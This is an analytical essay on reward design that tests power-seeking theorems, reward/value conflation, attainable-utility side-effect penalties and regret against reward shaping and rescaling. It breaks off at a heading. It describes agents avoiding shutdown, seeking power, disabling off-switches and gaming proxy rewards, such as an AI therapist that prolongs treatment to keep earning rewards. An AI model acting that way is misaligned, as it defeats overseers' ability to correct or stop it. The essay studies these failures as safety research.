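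The shaping example strengthens this objection. Thorstad suggests that the theorems are most naturally read as a claim about nearby agents, which slightly different training might have produced. But an orbit depends on how the designers wrote the reward function, and equivalent reward functions can have different orbits. Unless training happens to permute the numbers in the reward function as written, there is no reason to expect the orbit to match the set of nearby agents.

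Turner and colleagues had already conceded that some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They argue that without such information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking, and that even with it, designers may find it hard to avoid the harmful permutations. The remaining dispute is about how much designers know and can control in training, which the theorems do not address.

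Thorstad's second objection concerns how the environment is divided into states. If the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, the theorems imply that most permutations now favour entering Dreamland. In the five-state environment, a small Dreamland is enough. If D becomes three connected states with independent uniform rewards, and the agent can also stay in any of them, the POWER of entering D rises from 1/2 to 3/4, above the 2/3 of H.

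Defenders of the theorems must then either accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make shutdown attractive, or reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Giving those three states identical rewards brings the POWER of Dreamland back to 1/2. But most permutations scatter the identical rewards among other states, so this reply gives up counting all permutations equally, which is how the theorems reached their conclusion about shutdown. The reply still seems to me the better option mathematically, because a count of options means little until we specify which differences between states matter to the agent.

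Thorstad also argues that the theorems support the wrong premise. The tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people could not easily stop an agent whose goals would disempower humanity, but it is not evidence that agents will have such goals. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve whatever it wants, which may be to save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that farsighted optimal agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else.

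Tarsney, replying to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, defends a narrower claim. Power in the sense of available lotteries need not come at anyone's expense. For example, if each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer. Tarsney expects the results to be most predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because almost every utility function ranks that position above the alternatives. The results may predict very little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

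## Rewards confused with the value of what they lead to

POWER compares states by how much value an agent could get from them. Value also helps define one mistake in reward functions, which is rewarding an agent for reaching a promising position as though that position were the goal.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the mistake with an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the second case, eating vegetables is an *instrumental goal*, a means to an end, and health is the *terminal goal*, an end in itself. An assistant that confuses the two will keep cooking vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

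### The definition

Let r be the true reward function, which here depends only on the current state, and let V\* be its optimal value function. A *proxy* is a reward function r̂ that the agent optimises in place of r. The proxy *conflates* reward and value if

cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the *degree of conflation*. When β is close to 0 the proxy is almost the true reward, and when β is 1 it treats value as reward. The definition also assumes that V\* is not just a rescaled and shifted copy of r.

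The paper's agents maximise their long-run average reward per step, without discounting. V\*(s) is therefore a relative value, the total amount by which rewards from s onwards exceed that average.

Marklund and colleagues include c and k so that β stays the same when someone rescales or shifts the proxy. They consider this appropriate because neither change affects preferences among policies. Rescaling or shifting the true reward doesn't change β either. Doubling r doubles V\*, but c can absorb the factor of two, and adding a constant to r doesn't change relative values. But shaping doesn't affect preferences among policies either, so by the same reasoning β should be invariant to shaping.

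### How a little conflation can do a lot of harm

The paper's main example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward M. In the common state, the action "move" takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal takes it to the terminal goal, which always leads back to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal.

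Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An agent that always moves spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one step at each goal, so its average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12. Its worst option is to stop at the instrumental goal and receive −1 at every step. Yet the instrumental goal has a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. With the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. Mixing these values into the reward makes stopping at the instrumental goal optimal once β exceeds about 0.13.

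Marklund and colleagues prove that any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a degree of at least 0.1, they prove it for M above 900 and ε below 1/30. They expect similar problems wherever an agent can't visit the high-reward states often but can stay in states with high value and low reward.

Learning rewards from human choices can produce such proxies. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models a person who compares two short stretches of behaviour by adding the reward so far to the value they expect afterwards. A common learning method assumes that only the reward so far matters. Marklund and colleagues show that if such a person compares enough single steps from shared starting states, this method learns V\*, up to a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the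 agent then stops at the instrumental goal for any M above about 1.08.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, because a cured patient would leave and end the proxy rewards. In another of their examples, an agent whose true goal is to shut down might get proxy rewards for steps towards shutdown, and stay on to repeat those steps. Marklund and colleagues concede that real proxies are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value, so their definition is probably too strict for practical cases.

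### Shaping removes the error

We can test the definition in the five-state environment by taking V\* to be the discounted optimal value with γ = 1/2. Let the true reward be 1 at A, 0.6 at D and 0 elsewhere. Going to D is worth 0.6 and going to H and then A is worth 0.5, so D is the better choice.

The table gives the proxy with β = 1/2 for this reward before and after shaping with the standard potential, which is 1 at A and B and 0 elsewhere.

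| State | r | V\* | Proxy | Shaped r | Shaped V\* | New proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| H | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

The scores here omit the proxy reward at S, which every course collects. Under the first proxy, going to H and then A scores 1.0 and going to D scores 0.9, so conflation causes an error. Under the new proxy, the scores are 0.75 and 0.9, so the error disappears, although the true preferences and β are the same.

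The general reason is that shaping lowers V\*(s) by Φ(s), and the proxy pays out V\* at every step. With c = 1 and k = 0, the new proxy is

r̂' = r̂ + (1 − β)[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] − βΦ(s).

The middle term is ordinary shaping and doesn't affect the comparison. The last term subtracts βΦ(s) from the agent's reward for every step it spends in s. This takes 0.25 from the course through H to A and nothing from the course to D, so the term isn't shaping. If the potential at A and B is x, the course through H scores 1 − x/4, so the error disappears when x exceeds 0.4 and gets worse when x is negative. The paper's average-reward setting has the same leftover term, apart from a constant.

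Shaping the true reward while keeping the proxy fixed is more damaging, because it changes the verdict. The first proxy conflates the original r and V\* to degree 1/2. It doesn't conflate the shaped pair to any degree, because every mixture of those two gives H and A equal rewards, while the proxy gives them 0.5 and 1.5. An agent optimizing the proxy still goes to H when the true preferences favour D. Shaping the proxy instead of the true reward also hides the conflation. With the standard potential, the proxy reward becomes 1 at both H and A, while every mixture of the original r and V\* gives A a reward exactly 1 higher than H.

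### Ends and means can trade places

Under the original reward, H is purely a means, because it has no reward of its own and its value of 1 comes entirely from A. If we raise the potential at A and B to 2, the shaped reward is 1 at H, 0 at A and −1 at B. H is now an end, and the agent goes on to A only to avoid the penalty at B. The three courses still score 0.6, 0.5 and 0. Which states count as ends therefore depends on which of several equivalent reward functions we start from.

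In the limiting case, the potential is V\* itself, which makes every optimal value zero. For β below 1, the mixture is then a positive multiple of the shaped reward, so the shaped reward counts as a conflation of itself and its own value, to every degree between 0 and 1. The paper's extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), proves that β is unique, but the proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Shaping by V\* usually breaks that condition. In the five-state environment, the reward at S becomes 0 for going to D and −0.1 for going to H, so the limiting case lies outside the definition as published.

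Averaged over next states, this shaped reward is the optimal advantage function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual learning method recovers an approximation of this function when people judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available. Using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies, which may help explain why the method often works well. An approximation can fail if the best action in some state has a learned advantage other than zero, because the agent may then gain or lose reward by looping.

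The advantage and a conflated proxy both contain V\*. The advantage includes the change in value when the agent moves, so waiting on the top rung of the ladder counts as a loss, whereas a conflated proxy gives the agent the rung's value as reward at every step it stays there.

### Singling out one reward function

Defenders of the definition can reply that designers often know which reward function they mean. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where a designer can assign 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. Protecting the queen then matters only as a means of winning. If the designer speeds up training with a potential that counts pieces, the queen can still be treated as only a means. The reply seems right to the extent that someone has written down the true reward function and can say which parts are shaping. But conflation is most worrying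 when nobody has done so and the agent has to learn the reward from people.

Another reply is that training uses one particular reward function, even if others are equivalent. That is a fact about how the agent was trained, but an observer can't recover the reward function from the agent's behaviour without knowing its starting Q-value estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two agents that learn by correcting their Q-value estimates after each step. One receives rewards shaped by a potential function Φ. The other receives unshaped rewards but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. Given the same experiences, the two agents make identical corrections. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided that their choices depend only on the differences between estimates in a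 state.

Observing a fully trained agent doesn't help either. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that receive a bonus for randomness and so take every action with some probability. They prove that for any such policy and any function v of the state, exactly one reward function of state and action makes the policy optimal with value function v. The V\* in the definition of conflation could therefore be any function of the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions.

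The definition is well-posed only with an added assumption that rules out every potential except a constant. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state is enough in some environments. Shaped rewards meet that requirement only if all actions in a state lead to the same expected potential. In the three-state example, this forces the common state and the instrumental goal to have equal potentials, and then does the same for the instrumental and terminal goals, so all three potentials are equal. The requirement therefore protects the paper's central example from this kind of shaping. It doesn't protect the five-state environment, because no state there offers a choice between D or H on one side and A or B on the other.

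Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar restriction to separate reward from value. Their method fits a state-only reward term and a separate shaping term. In deterministic environments that meet a condition on how states connect, the reward term recovers the true reward and the shaping term recovers V\*, each up to a constant. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found environments that meet this condition but where the method fails, and replaced that condition with one on the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities.

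A state-only requirement also depends on what counts as a state, and Van Roy notes that people may have different states in mind from the agent's. Suppose that each state in the three-state example also records the previous one. Shaping with a potential that depends only on the previous state then keeps rewards state-only, because the agent's next action can't change its current state. If that potential is the previous state's V\*, the shaped reward is r(s) + V\*(s) − V\*(previous state), and its relative value is V\*(s) − V\*(previous state), up to a constant. These differences average to zero over a long run, so every mixture with β below 1 ranks policies by their true average reward. The agent therefore no longer stops at the instrumental goal.

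Another option is to fix some of the rewards in advance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes how economists do this with an "anchor" action whose reward they assume they know in every state. A potential Φ leaves those rewards unchanged only if Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s')] under the anchor action, and when γ is below 1, the only solution is Φ = 0. In the five-state environment, knowing that each step in A has a reward of exactly 1 rules out the standard potential, which lowers that reward to 0.5.

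One can also specify how the agent should behave under other conditions, such as a different discount factor. At γ = 0.9, shaping built for γ = 1/2 lowers the value of going through H to A from 8.1 to 4.5, below the 5.4 for going to D, so the original and shaped rewards lead to different choices. Cao and colleagues show that an agent's policies under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this.

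When a reward function is learned from people's choices, it also matters which stretches of behaviour they compare. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, shaping changes the score of a stretch only by the potential of its starting state, so only comparisons between stretches with different starting states can reveal that potential. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. Their method, which learns reward and expected value separately, recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range. It learned faster when both stretches ended in the same state, because the expected values then cancelled out.

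## Penalising side effects with attainable utility

Reward functions usually leave out most of the things an agent shouldn't damage. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may not think to penalise it for breaking a vase on the way. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a general penalty for such *side effects*. They expect designers to make mistakes and correct them later, so they want the agent to remain able to do well under the corrected reward function. Since nobody knows in advance what that function will be, AUP penalises the agent for changing how well it could do under a range of other reward functions.

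Like the conflated proxies, AUP puts values into the agent's reward. But it uses the difference between the values of two actions, so shaping leaves part of the definition unchanged.

### The penalty and its divisor

The designer supplies the main reward function R and a finite set of *auxiliary* reward functions, which can be random. The agent also has a *no-op*, an action that does nothing. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the optimal Q-value under the i-th auxiliary reward function, then

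PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

The weight λ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. Gains in attainable value count as impact as well as losses, partly because an agent that avoids being switched off increases its attainable value under almost every auxiliary reward.

Turner and colleagues added the divisor to make the penalty "roughly invariant" to the size of the auxiliary values, which is arbitrary. They allow the divisor to be either the penalty of some mild action or SCALE, for which they require positive auxiliary rewards.

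Shaping does not change PENALTY. If each auxiliary reward has its own potential Φᵢ, then Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, no-op) both fall by Φᵢ(s), which cancels in the difference. A constant shift also cancels. SCALE does not take a difference, so shaping lowers it by the sum of the potentials at s.

Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, with γ = 0.9, whose attainable value is 6 after the no-op, 3 after action a and 5 after a mild action. The mild action's penalty is then 1.

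| Change to the auxiliary reward | Q(no-op) | Q(a) | PENALTY | Divided by SCALE | Divided by the mild action's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Multiply by 10 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Add 1 to every step | 16 | 13 | 3 | 3/16 | 3 |
| Subtract 0.2 from every step | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Shape with Φ(s) = 5 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SCALE handles rescaling, as intended, but under the other changes the ratio ranges from 3/16 to 3. If the potential were 6, the divisor would be zero. Any larger potential would make it negative, and AUP would then reward the agent for having an impact.

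### A hidden choice of zero

Requiring positive rewards rules out the last row, since positive rewards can't add up to −2, but it doesn't rule out the row above. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 0.6 at every step if the agent does nothing and 0.3 at every step after action a. Subtracting 0.2 from both leaves 0.4 and 0.1, which are still positive, but the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Subtracting almost 0.3 instead brings the ratio close to 1, and adding a large constant brings it close to 0.

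So the requirement keeps the divisor positive but does not determine where zero should be. Any bounded reward function becomes positive if the designer adds a large enough constant, and the size of that constant determines how strict the penalty is. Saying that an action destroys half of the attainable utility is like saying that today is twice as hot as yesterday, because both ratios depend on an arbitrary zero point.

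Retuning λ cannot undo the effect of the shift, because SCALE varies from state to state and so the shift weakens the penalty more in some states than in others. In a second state, where the no-op is worth 60 and some action is worth 30, the ratio is 0.5, as it is in the first. Adding 1 to the reward at every step lowers the ratio to about 0.19 in the first state and 0.43 in the second, and no single λ restores both.

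The mild-action divisor avoids these problems. Turner and colleagues prove that, with such a divisor, R_AUP stays the same when every auxiliary reward is multiplied by the same positive constant and shifted by the same amount. The cancellation above extends their result to shaping, even when each auxiliary reward has a different potential. But the mild action must have some impact in every state, or the divisor is zero.

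### Adding up several auxiliary rewards

Neither divisor corrects for rescaling the auxiliary rewards separately. Adding a second auxiliary reward that is worth 6 whether the agent takes action a or does nothing makes the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE 3/12 = 0.25. Multiplying only the first auxiliary reward by 10 changes the ratio to 30/66, or about 0.45. Multiplying only the second by 10 changes it to 3/66, or about 0.05.

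Rescaling one auxiliary can also change the ranking of actions. Suppose action b leaves the first auxiliary at 6 and lowers the second from 6 to 2. Its penalty is 4, against 3 for action a, so b has the larger impact. Multiplying the first auxiliary by 10 raises the penalty of a to 30 and leaves that of b at 4, so a now has the larger impact. Since all actions in a state share one divisor, dividing by it can't restore the original ranking. POWER has the same difficulty, since rescaling goals separately changed how much each counted in the average.

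One repair is to divide each auxiliary's difference by the mild action's effect on that auxiliary before adding the results. If the mild action lowers both auxiliaries by 1, the penalties are 3 for a and 4 for b, and rescaling, shifting or shaping the auxiliary rewards doesn't change them. But if the designer had picked a mild action that lowers the second auxiliary by 2, b's penalty would be 2 and a would have the larger impact. The repair replaces an arbitrary unit with a choice of reference action, which people can at least inspect.

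| Divisor | Common rescaling | Shift or shaping | Separate rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | Same ratio | Ratio changes | Ratio changes |
| Penalty of a mild action | Same ratio | Same ratio | Ratio changes |
| Mild action's effect on each auxiliary | Same ratio | Same ratio | Same ratio |
| No divisor | Penalty changes | Same penalty | Penalty changes |

### Baselines and delayed effects

An impact penalty compares the agent's situation with a *baseline*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the baseline in this literature is a reference for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. AUP's one-step penalty uses the *stepwise inaction* baseline, meaning that it compares acting now with doing nothing now. Two older options are the *starting state* and the *inaction* baseline, which is the state the environment would be in if the agent had never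 acted.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used conveyor-belt environments to show how the two older baselines can fail. In one environment, a belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Agents penalised for departing from the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of the belt. Under most penalties with the inaction baseline, it collected the reward for saving the vase, then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline avoided both behaviours.

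Its own weakness is that it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the agent is not penalised. The usual remedy is a *rollout*, which simulates several further steps of doing nothing after the action and after the no-op, and compares the auxiliary values of the two resulting states. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later steps.

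This repair loses the invariance of the one-step penalty, because the two simulated paths end in different states with different potentials, which no longer cancel. Starting-state and inaction baselines have the same problem.

The five-state environment shows the effect when its original reward (1 per step in D and 3 in A) is the only auxiliary reward and "doing nothing" means going to D from S and to B from H. The table gives the undivided penalties as the potential at A and B increases.

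| Comparison | No shaping | Φ = 1 at A and B | Φ = 2 at A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from S: going to H or to D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rollout from S: ending in B or in D | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Starting state: being in A | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Starting state: being in B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Inaction: being in A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Inaction: being in B | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Without shaping, ending up in A counts as a bigger side effect than ending up in B, but with a potential of 2 it counts as a smaller one on both older baselines.

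The rollout penalty depends on shaping for the same reason POWER does. It compares only the final states, which leaves out the rewards on the way there, and those rewards contain the other half of each shaping term. Including them, suitably discounted, would restore the invariance. Going to H and then B is worth 0 in total from S, and staying in D is worth 1, so the rollout penalty would be 1 for every potential. But an effect k steps away would be multiplied by γᵏ, which would weaken the penalty for the delayed effects that rollouts are meant to catch.

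Rollouts also miss some delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the beginning of the episode, which again means comparing different states.

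The choice of baseline remains unsettled. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) call it an unsolved problem to find a baseline that lets the agent close the door without also encouraging it to put the vase back on the belt. They add that doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance when the agent is driving on a highway. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for a penalty based on imagined Q-values.

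### The 2019 gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each with one tempting side effect:

- *Options*: pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck
- *Damage*: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- *Correction*: disabling an off-switch
- *Offset*: saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- *Interference*: stopping a pallet that is on its way to someone

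The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or, in *Offset*, for saving the vase. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary reward functions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent learned their Q-values over 6,000 episodes. The discount factor was 0.996, λ was 0.67 and the divisor was SCALE. Most versions of the agent then used rollouts in a perfect model of the environment to plan nine steps ahead.

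| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, one-step penalty | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
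| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Random auxiliary rewards worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in *Options*. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of very different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting some protects others.

Only the version with rollouts passed every test, and its penalty depends on shaping. The one-step version has an invariant penalty, but it failed *Correction* because the effect of disabling the switch comes too late for its one-step comparison. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the one-step penalty for disabling the switch is 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor they used. These experiments don't measure how much shaping matters in practice, because every auxiliary reward came from the same range and none had shaping added.

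### λ is a price in units of the main reward

In these grids, the agent stopped going to the goal once λ exceeded 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and sets every auxiliary value to zero. PENALTY then equals SCALE, so their ratio is 1 and the goal is worth 1 − λ. This holds for any set of positive auxiliary rewards, so here SCALE works as its designers intended.

The threshold is 1 only because the reward for reaching the goal is 1. If the reward were 100, the threshold would be 100, and a λ of 0.67, which takes away two thirds of the original reward, would take away less than 1% of the new one. Turner and colleagues prove that, in general, when the main reward is multiplied by c, multiplying λ by c keeps the optimal policy the same. Shaping the main reward requires no change to λ, because the penalty doesn't depend on R and R_AUP gains only an ordinary shaping term.

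They also suggest that λ can loosely express how far the designer believes the main reward might be wrong. That reading needs a fixed unit, because switching from dollars to cents can change λ a hundredfold without changing the designer's doubt. Lindner and colleagues note that λ generally has to perform a "unit-conversion" between penalty and reward, but they treat AUP and relative reachability as partly exempt because both already measure utility. That exemption seems too generous, since two utilities need not share a unit, and AUP's ratio has no unit, so λ has to supply one.

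A rule for choosing λ can survive rescaling of the main reward even though a fixed λ does not. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method uses the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its task, and that weight doubles if the main reward doubles. Turner and colleagues similarly propose starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a designer lowering λ in fixed steps could jump from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. They also describe λ as the Lagrange multiplier of a constraint. A designer could therefore cap total impact directly, and the cap would stay the same when the main reward is rescaled.

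No choice of λ can determine how the penalty weighs different kinds of impact against each other. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The system may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. Raising λ eventually makes the system shut the plant down, but never makes it prefer the process with harmless waste.

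### Reachability as a fixed unit

*Relative reachability*, the measure in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, avoids arbitrary units by fixing the auxiliary rewards in advance. There is one for each state, and it pays 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. Its optimal value is the *reachability* of the state, which is lower the longer the agent needs to get there. Without discounting, it is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline:

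d = (1/|S|) Σ max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state, 0),

where |S| is the number of states. In the five-state environment without discounting, an agent in D has lost access to H, A and B compared with an agent in H, which gives a penalty of 3/5. An agent in H has lost only D compared with an agent in D, a penalty of 1/5.

This is the best case for fixing a zero and a unit by definition. A reachability of 0 means the agent can't reach the state, and 1 means it can reach it for certain, so we can't multiply reachability by 10 or add a constant. Shaping the indicator rewards would change the penalty, because the formula compares different states, but a shaped indicator no longer measures reachability.

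The decision to count all states equally remains. Krakovna and colleagues place their measure and AUP in one family of penalties, Σ wₓ f(difference in value x), where f either takes the absolute value or counts only losses. Multiplying one source of value by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its weight wₓ by 10. They acknowledge that people care about some states much more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

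Equal weights also depend on how someone divides the world into states, as in Thorstad's Dreamland objection to the power-seeking theorems. If D becomes three connected states, moving to H rather than D loses three states out of seven, and so does moving to D rather than H, although the two losses differed by a factor of three before the change.

The 2020 method keeps the 0–1 rewards but presents them as possible future tasks, each equally likely. In deterministic environments with a baseline, it gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The equal weights are now a probability distribution over tasks, which is easier to argue about because a designer may have some idea of what the agent will have to do next.

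### Larger environments and newer penalties

Computing reachability between all pairs of states is feasible only in tiny environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures in general apply only to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on a much larger grid, with billions of states, in SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers counted disturbed green cells as side effects.

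Attainable utility preservation (AUP) used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a neural network trained to compress the game screen into one number. On the task with randomly appearing cells, AUP earned 11% more reward than the same learning algorithm without a penalty and caused 61% fewer side effects. On another task, it removed only a quarter of the side effects. On the remaining task, it removed more than a third but earned less reward than the algorithm without a penalty.

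For these experiments the researchers dropped SCALE and divided only by the number of auxiliary rewards. Without SCALE, shifting or shaping the auxiliary reward doesn't change the one-step penalty, but rescaling it does. The network's output has no natural unit, and the researchers note that the auxiliary reward is not comparable across trials. By default, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and as the researchers raised it further, the agent stopped moving entirely. If the network's output had been ten times larger, a λ of 0.1 would have had the same effect as a λ of 1.

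Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same penalty to arbitrary scores from several overseers. They also leave out the divisor, because their method continually adjusts λ in response to observed harm. This adjustment can compensate for a change of unit shared by all the scores, but an overseer whose scores are ten times larger still has ten times the influence.

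Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to agents that can't observe the full state. The penalty is the average change in the auxiliary utilities' expected values, computed under the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. All the utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty needs no divisor. This range limits how much any one utility can count, but a utility that only varies between 0 and 0.1 will still count for less than one that uses the full range.

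If task rewards never exceed B in size, Nayebi's proof also requires the weight on the impact penalty to be more than 2B/|c| times the weight on the task, where c is a constant between −1 and 0. With c = −0.5, the penalty needs more than 4 times the task's weight when B is 1, and more than 40 times when B is 10.

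## Regret and reward hacking

Penalties such as AUP try to limit in advance the damage from a badly chosen reward function. *Regret* measures the damage afterwards. It is the highest expected return any policy could have achieved, minus the return of the policy the agent used:

regret(π) = max J − J(π).

In the five-state environment with its original reward, the best course scores 1.5 and going to D scores 1, so an agent that goes to D has a regret of 0.5.

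### Regret has a zero but no unit

Shaping and constant shifts move every policy's score by the same amount, so they cancel when we subtract one score from another. Rescaling multiplies the difference by the scaling factor. Suppose the best policy scores 10, the worst scores 0 and the agent scores 7. The agent's regret is 3, and doubling the reward raises it to 6, but regret divided by the gap between the best and worst scores stays at 0.3.

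| Change to the reward | Best | Worst | Agent | Regret | Regret / (best − worst) | Agent / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Multiply by 5 | 50 | 0 | 35 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shaping that lowers all returns by 4 | 6 | −4 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shaping that lowers all returns by 10 | 0 | −10 | −3 | 3 | 0.3 | undefined |

Dividing by the range from worst to best return removes both the unit and the arbitrary zero. Under equivalent rewards the scores satisfy J' = aJ + b, so b cancels in each difference and a cancels in the ratio. Dividing by the best return alone removes the unit but makes the result depend on the arbitrary zero again, as SCALE did for AUP.

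Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the range for this purpose when they state what a measure of distance between reward functions should guarantee. They argue that the size of a loss is uninformative because it depends on the scale of the reward, and that we want to know how much the agent lost relative to what it could have gained. They also object to dividing by the size of the reward function (the square root of the sum of its squared rewards), because that can be huge while the range is tiny. Shaping can increase the size without changing the range. Over the seven possible moves in the five-state environment, the original reward has size 3.2, and a potential of 20 at A and B raises this to 18.7. The regret of going to D then falls from 0.16 to 0.03 when divided by the size, but stays at 1/3 when divided by the range.

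Dividing by the range makes normalised regret depend on options the agent never takes. If someone adds a lever to the first example that would bring the return down to −990, the range becomes 1,000 and the agent's normalised regret falls from 0.3 to 0.003, even though the agent never touches the lever and behaves exactly as before. One catastrophic option therefore makes every other mistake look negligible, and the ranking of two agents in different environments may reverse because one environment contains a worse disaster.

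Measuring regret against a reference policy avoids this. If a standard policy scores 5, the agent's regret is 3/5 of the gap between that policy and the best one, whether or not there is a lever. Rescaling, shifts and shaping don't change this fraction. Someone has to choose a reference policy that is worse than the best one, much as the designer of an AUP penalty has to choose a mild action.

### Minimax regret

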